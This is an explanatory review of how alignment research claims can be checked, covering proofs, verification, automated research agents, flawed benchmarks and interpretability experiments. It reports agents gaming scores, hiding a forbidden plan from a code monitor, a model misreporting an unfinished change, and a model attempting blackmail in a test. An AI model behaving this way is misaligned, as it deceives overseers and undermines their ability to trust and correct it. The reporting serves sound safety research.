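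The paper also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can always decide whether the modified agent will ever violate these properties, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Nayebi avoids this problem by asking only about a fixed number of future steps, for which an efficient randomised check exists.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Elliott Thornley, 2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to sacrifice something else they value. The result is useful because it shows that designers have to drop at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes dropping completeness, which roughly requires that an agent can rank any two options. His agents would have no preference between being shut down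 sooner and later, and would prefer one outcome to another only when both last the same length of time.

These theorems help with a real system only if their assumptions hold there, which is something researchers can investigate to varying degrees.

| Theorem | Assumption | Can anyone check it in a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The policy is optimal | Only where researchers can compute the best action, as in chess endgames with few pieces |
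| Turner and colleagues | The agent sees the full state | Yes in a simulation; it is false for an AI acting in the world |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Training is retargetable | Partly, by training many small models on different rewards |
| Nayebi | Five utilities in strict priority | Yes, if developers build the agent that way; ordinary language models have no such parts |
| Nayebi | Small average error in each utility | On cases where people know the right answer; not on unfamiliar ones |
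| Nayebi | Planning is close to optimal | Only in small environments |
| Thornley | The agent has preferences of the required kind | Partly, by observing repeated choices in tests |

Thornley and colleagues made a start on the last one in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where choices are easy to count, to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs while still doing well within each. Neither these experiments nor the theorem shows whether a large model would choose the same way when shutdown had serious consequences.

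### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), the largest proposal for using proofs, describes a family of approaches that try to write these assumptions down. Each approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

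Suppose an AI controls a chemical tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. In the world model, random disturbances change the pressure by at most 0.2 bar per step. When the pressure is 9 bar or less, a gate stops the AI from adding more than 0.5 bar per step. Above 9, the gate stops the AI from adding any pressure and opens a vent that removes 0.5 bar per step. From 9 or below, the next pressure is at most 9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 9.7. From between 9 and 10, it is at most 10 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 9.7. A tank that starts at or below 10 bar therefore never exceeds 10 bar.

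The approach is attractive mainly because this proof holds for any AI behind the gate, including a scheming one, and nobody has to understand the AI. The proof still assumes that the vent never jams and that the AI can't persuade a technician to bypass the gate. Engineers can inspect the vent, but the assumption about the technician is much harder to put into a world model.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the more ambitious argument that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. AI would write the programs and find the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple proof checker. They also propose hardware that runs only when given proof that certain conditions hold, and they hope that researchers can extract what a neural network has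 learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to the world. He thinks we cannot build good enough models for the threats people care about most. For instance, predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm people could require a model of the human body far beyond current biology, and measurements of the body's starting condition that nobody can make. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous. He also notes that a user can quickly recheck a proof about software, but someone has to inspect a physical device, perhaps repeatedly, to confirm its condition.

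Omohundro answered in the comments, and Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wrote *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach accept that every guarantee depends on a world model, but they don't think the model has to predict everything. Engineers use conservative bounds and safety margins to design bridges without simulating each atom. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence outside an approved list, so nobody would need to predict what the refused sequences would do. A world model can also include uncertainty, and developers can start with narrow uses.

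The reply works well for the synthesiser and for other systems that stay useful when people forbid whatever they cannot model. It works less well for a general assistant that writes code and gives advice, because the assistant's value comes from doing things nobody listed in advance. A specification for the assistant would need a formal definition of harm, and people would have to judge whether that definition was right.

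Formal verification can prove that conventional software meets its specification, but the proof can leave out real risks. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) proves that about 8,700 lines of C code at the core of an operating system implement their specification. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. Spectre, a group of processor attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits this kind of leak, so the proof remained valid but didn't rule out those attacks.

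### What researchers have proved about actual networks

A proof about a network's own parameters avoids one source of doubt, because the network in the theorem is the network people use. The usual target is *robustness*, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For an image x and a classifier f, it is the claim that:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

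There are far too many altered images to test. Testing can also miss failures that someone has hidden, since cryptographers have shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Verification programs instead follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for −x. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds gives a limit of 2 on their sum. The sum is actually at most 1, because the neurons are never active together. The limit of 2 is valid but loose, and such errors can build up over many layers until the final bound is useless. An exact analysis tracks which neurons can be active together, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

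Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that exact verification of ReLU networks, a common type, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method still worked on small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden neurons. They proved, for example, that a network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

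Larger networks have weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) classify many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and choose the most common label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and certifiably robust on 49% of test images, for changes of total size up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 is about the same as changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or spreading a much fainter change over the whole picture. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. It also doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, which may change the pixel values by more than 0.5.

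Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how well a network does its whole task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. In the main case, each input was four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models had a single layer and fewer than ten thousand parameters. Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but larger systems have far too many possible inputs for this method.

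The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. Roughly, a model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A proof can use the model's parameters to bound how strongly the model favours the largest number and how much the other numbers could interfere. It then handles large groups of inputs at once, and counts an input as a failure if the bound is too weak to guarantee the right answer. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy even if the explanation is partly wrong, because a bad explanation only leads to a lower minimum.

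Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and more faithful explanations of the model gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was noise in the parameters that no explanation accounted for. Each piece of noise had a small effect, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the effects all add up rather than cancel out.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs to test. Their proof ran three times faster than testing every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer layers that process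 each position's information separately, which the models in the first study lacked. They explained how such a layer helps a small model add numbers on a clock face, and used the explanation to bound the layer's behaviour without testing every input.

In all three studies, a short formula defined the right answer, such as the largest of four numbers. To write a similar proof that a language model rarely deceives its users, researchers would need a formula for which of its answers are deceptive. The proof would also have to be much shorter, relative to the size of the network, than the proofs in these studies.

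## How far do working code and measured results check an answer?

Researchers can run a large network and measure what it does even when they can't prove anything useful about it. They need a set of test cases and a way to score them, not a formula that covers every possible answer. If an AI claims that its training method makes a model flatter users less, a sceptic can train the model again and compare the scores. This check doesn't rely on the AI's honesty, as long as the AI could not influence the test or the computer that ran it.

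A research problem is *outcome-gradable* when success is measured by a score on held-out data, meaning test cases not used for training. Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents worked on alignment problems of this kind.

### Nine agents and one number

The first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), concerned *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model, the teacher, provides the training signal for a stronger one, the student. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was preferred. The student had to learn from the teacher's labels, many of which were wrong, without seeing the correct ones.

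The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% when it trains on the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so its PGR is 0.75.

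Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each agent developed and tested its own ideas and shared its findings with the others in a forum. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

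The comparison was somewhat uneven because the agents started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers had tuned old ones. But the gap is large, and some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied partly on the fact that a preference should not depend on the order of the responses. If the student assigns response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, it should assign A the same chance when A comes second. The method adjusted the student towards predictions that were both confident and consistent across the two orders, which requires no correct labels. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. That supports Christiano's view that checking is easier than finding,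 at least for this kind of problem. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will produce ideas that are harder to verify.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could retune a method's settings but not change its parts. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

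Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of reading the large model's preferences was at fault. The technical report gives the method's PGR as 0.78, so it was not the one that scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method" and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also describes it as the best one. One failed trial is little evidence about the agents' other methods, but it shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful gain on a large one.

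### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents found ways to raise the PGR that didn't involve learning from a weak teacher. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, they ran the solutions against their own tests, so they could find the answer without using either model. Others trained many versions of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or used the server's replies to work out the correct labels for individual test cases.

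Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but they predicted none of these tricks. When they fixed one problem, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

Testing on different data didn't always expose such tricks. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on a separate set of problems that came from another source or were harder, because those problems contained the same patterns. Held-out data helps only if it lacks the accidental patterns of the original data.

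Unlimited submissions can inflate even an honest method's score, because the agents keep whatever happens to do well on the test set. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high. The agents developed the best method on chat data, so its results in mathematics and coding are better evidence that it works.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, used stricter rules and a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. An AI monitor read the code first and rejected methods that used test data or copied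 the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents never saw the test examples.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

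For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The table below gives the winning method's score on the visible benchmarks and the main way the hidden one differed from them.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed | What was different in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
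| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | The model acts as an agent with tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new family of attacks and a new grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation absent from the visible tests |
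| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents had used |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking whether summaries are consistent |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. The broader gains are fairly good evidence that the methods changed more than performance on particular tests. Some hidden benchmarks were a much harder test of this than others, because new games from a familiar benchmark are a smaller change than giving a chatbot tools.

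The winning score is also the highest of about 150 for each failure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner would then score about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Testing the winner again on fresh cases removes it, and the hidden benchmarks provided such a test of the claim that the methods help at all.

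The training also made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, yet all ten passed the study's capability check. A method failed that check if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the check could miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Someone who read only that the methods passed might conclude that the training had left these abilities intact.

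### What the human comparison measured

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

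But the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. Most people would do better with 150 attempts than with one. The study therefore shows that a lot of cheap trial and error can beat a single expert suggestion when a score is available. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The study doesn't show that the agents have better ideas, and it isn't presented as a direct comparison.

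In a fairer test of the ideas, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. The agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, so the result suggests that the starting point mattered little once they could search.

Chen and colleagues scanned the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%, which is less than the April study might lead one to expect. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan in the description the monitor would read. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

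The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the researchers caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, but it was also the model behind the agents, and a copy of a model may overlook the same things as the original. To estimate how much cheating the model missed, researchers could plant known examples in the records and count how many it found. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure is a poor guide to an agent that tries hard to hide its cheating.

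They also made an early attempt at the harder problem of improving a model more capable than the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the failed production trial in April, but the agent had been optimising its score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

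### Research questions without a score

In both studies, the researchers had chosen the problem and the measure of success before the agents began. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents aren't given a score to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

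Kirgis and colleagues had a good reason not to rely on ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. The original authors had spent months on the questions and could tell better than ordinary reviewers whether an agent had made progress.

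They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments, but they chose small or artificial datasets, abandoned promising ideas after weak tests, and seldom reconsidered their overall approach. In the project on changing data, the agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, which a few failed attempts can't establish.

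Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents often replaced exciting claims with disappointing but better-supported ones, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. A reader could have rerun the code and confirmed the numbers without learning that the experiments failed to answer the question.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed the worst ones among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and we can't tell from this experiment whether this one would recognise a good paper.

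Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, but only the August agents had a score. They could also do well with variations on published methods, and 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy followed the same earlier approach. But a conference paper needs a new contribution. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference in results comes from the missing score and how much from the need for a new idea.

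There is also reason for caution because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team published the reviews, and another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The team planned to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

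### Reports that sound better than the work

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes similar failures he saw while using AI agents for difficult projects. In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because they tested the old code. The model's report described the change as "additive", and Greenblatt had to ask directly before the model reported that it had not done the job.

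In another case, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and one of them cheated. Greenblatt asked another AI to combine their approaches and describe the differences. That AI did not clearly say that one approach was cheating, although it said so immediately when he asked. He wasted time on the combined version because the cheating had made one approach look better than it was.

Greenblatt finds that a second AI helps as a reviewer but that a confident write-up can partly fool it, sometimes even when he has told it what kind of cheating to look for. A reviewer's scores can be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheats accomplish less but look better. Picking the work a reviewer scores highest can therefore favour exaggeration, as training for approval can.

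Greenblatt's account rests on personal experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, and he often can't tell a misaligned model from one that has made a mistake. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be much less of a problem within a year on the kinds of tasks he now gives AIs. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist where experts disagree and programs can't check the work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a different fault. They qualified their papers so heavily that the graders struggled to see what they had found.

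### When the answer key is wrong

In the examples so far, the scorer was right about individual cases, even when agents found ways around it. But a scorer can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard measure of AI programming. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

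*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected valid fixes that used another name. Other tests checked for features that the problem descriptions didn't ask for.

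The audit covered only problems that models found difficult, so we can't conclude that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%.

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, which they had presumably seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its reasoning on one of them shows that it remembered the required feature from the software's release notes. Passing a test this way is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem.

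OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

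Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, even though their answers seem clear-cut. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A program can correctly compare a model's answer with the official one and still misgrade it if the official answer is wrong.

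Researchers found these errors because people cared a lot about the scores and kept looking at them. Alignment benchmarks may get less scrutiny, and many use another language model as the scorer. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. If a flaw affects 5% of a benchmark's examples, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance of including none of them.

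### What a score leaves to judgement

If other researchers have repeated a result, the official answers are right and nobody cheated, the score establishes that a particular model gave acceptable answers in a particular set of cases. It also puts a statistical limit on how often the model would fail in cases drawn in the same way, but not in cases of a different kind. The August benchmarks averaged around 200 examples, and a model that passes all 200 could still fail in up to about 1.5% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level.

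People have to judge whether the cases tested are relevant to those users will present, using evidence such as results on new datasets and larger models. They also have to decide which failures to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Without a benchmark, an agent has nothing to optimise, and readers can't tell from good scores on other benchmarks that one is missing.

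Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems with a trustworthy score. But designing evaluations is a fuzzy task, so automating the search for methods makes human judgement about the evaluations more important.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with this too. If agents found a method that worked across many areas, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge fuzzier work, such as how well someone has planned a research project. But they would struggle to know whether it had worked. Researchers could calculate the PGR in April only because they had the correct labels, which they needed to measure both the student's score and the ceiling. They have no such labels for questions that people systematically misjudge. They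 would have to trust the method because it had succeeded on questions with known answers, and decide whether the new questions were similar enough.

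## Can explanations of a model's inner workings be tested?

A score records how a model did on the test cases, but not how it reached its answers. Knowing how it reached them could help researchers make better predictions about cases they never tested. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that looks for an algorithm that people can understand and that is what *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls a faithful simplification of a network's low-level detail.

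An explanation of a model's inner workings claims that a certain part of the network runs a certain algorithm. The part may be a *circuit* (a small subset of the network's neurons and connections) or a *direction* (a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents a concept). If an AI proposes the explanation, people can test it without trusting the AI, because they can change that part of the network themselves and see what happens.

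### Replacing a spider with an ant

Researchers first predict how the model's output would change if a certain part worked differently. They then remove that part's activity (*ablation*) or replace it with activity from another run (*patching*). For comparison, they make equally large changes elsewhere in the model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports many such tests on Anthropic's Claude models. The paper claims that the models hold a small set of concepts in a form they could put into words, and use these concepts for reasoning that never appears in the output. It compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought, but the tests don't depend on the comparison.

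They found the concepts with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers, the *state*, at every position. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the state at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final state / small change in this layer's state)

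Combining J with the model's usual method of turning final states into words gives one direction for each token (roughly, a word) in its vocabulary. Extra activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8 without mentioning a spider, but the J-lens picked up "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how much activity lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts. For example, a state with 9 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 and 9, and the rest would stay the same. The model's top answer changed to 6.

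Many kinds of damage could make a model miscount a spider's legs, but few would make it answer six, the correct number for an ant. An unchanged or unrelated answer would have counted against the explanation. On 50 similar questions, each with a random replacement from the same category, the predicted answer ranked first 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

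The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction overlapped with the direction for "8", so that exchanging spider for ant also partly exchanged 8 for 6. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network. But swapping the animals (or the equivalent in other questions) took effect about 17% earlier.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions worked as well. They estimated each concept's direction without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that imply the concept, and split the estimate into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped later layers from rebuilding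 the concept along the J-lens directions, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. If the remainder had worked as well as the J-lens part, that result would have refuted their claim that the J-lens directions have a special role.

Finally, the researchers predicted that the intervention would fail on routine processing, because they expected the model to need these concepts for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French". The model then called the language French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages. This is useful evidence because an intervention that simply pushed the model towards French would probably have affected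 the continuation too.

### An outside check

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers another rival explanation. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and get Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping Paris for another capital should work about as well as swapping France for another country. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better, which persuaded Nanda that the model does identify France first.

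Nanda and two junior researchers then tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and Nanda suspects their questions were too easy. The multilingual experiments replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic ones also failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the J-lens finds concepts with some effect on the output, but the Qwen results do not confirm the multi-step reasoning experiments, which he had found especially compelling in Claude.

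The J-lens may also work poorly on some models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, compares it with an older, simpler method for reading a model's state. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny and old, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but researchers should check that the J-lens works on a new model before using it there.

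Nanda has less confidence in interventions on longer pieces of writing. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. But the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because none of the original runs included blackmail, even those in which the model never mentioned a test.

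### Causal scrubbing

Patching one concept tests one consequence of an explanation. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it replaces everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. One of their test cases was a small model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced.

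A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before one has opened. Suppose we think that part A of the network checks the numbers, part B checks the order, and the output depends only on these two results. We can test this on the string (()) as follows:

1. Replace A's activity with its activity on another string with equal numbers, such as ))((.
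2. Replace B's activity with its activity on another string that passes the order check, such as ((().
3. Replace the activity of every other part that we consider irrelevant with its activity on random strings.

Neither ))(( nor ((() is balanced. But if our explanation is right, the model should still classify the original string as balanced, because A and B still carry the right results. If A also passed on other information the model uses, these replacements would scramble it and the model would do worse.

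Researchers repeat this for many strings and calculate how much of the model's performance survives. Loss is a measure of error, and the baseline is the loss when the model's outputs have no connection to the inputs:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

If the baseline loss is 0.70, the original loss is 0.10 and the scrubbed loss is 0.16, the explanation recovers 90% of the difference between the baseline and the original. The other 10% might be noise or the effect of a mechanism that the explanation leaves out. Because the score is an average, a mechanism that matters only for rare inputs would hardly affect it.

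A high score also means little if the explanation is vague. If someone claims only that the whole network matters, there is nothing to replace, so the explanation scores 100%. Researchers must therefore also check that every part they include is needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests six published circuits for this and other properties. Two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model, so they probably included unnecessary parts.

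### When a patch creates its own effect

An intervention can change the output in the predicted way by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with three neurons. In a network like theirs, neuron 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is always 0, though it does have a connection. Neuron 3 also copies the input, and the output is:

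output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

For an input of 1, the output is 1. Suppose we patch in activity from a run with an input of 5, along a direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. Neuron 1 differs by 4 between the runs and neuron 2 by 0, so the patch splits the difference equally and adds 2 to each. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. In normal use only neuron 3 carries the input to the output, but this result could lead us to conclude that neurons 1 and 2 do.

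Researchers can check for this problem by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. In this example, only neuron 2 remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing. A smaller patch that worked about as well as the original would have been evidence against the illusion.

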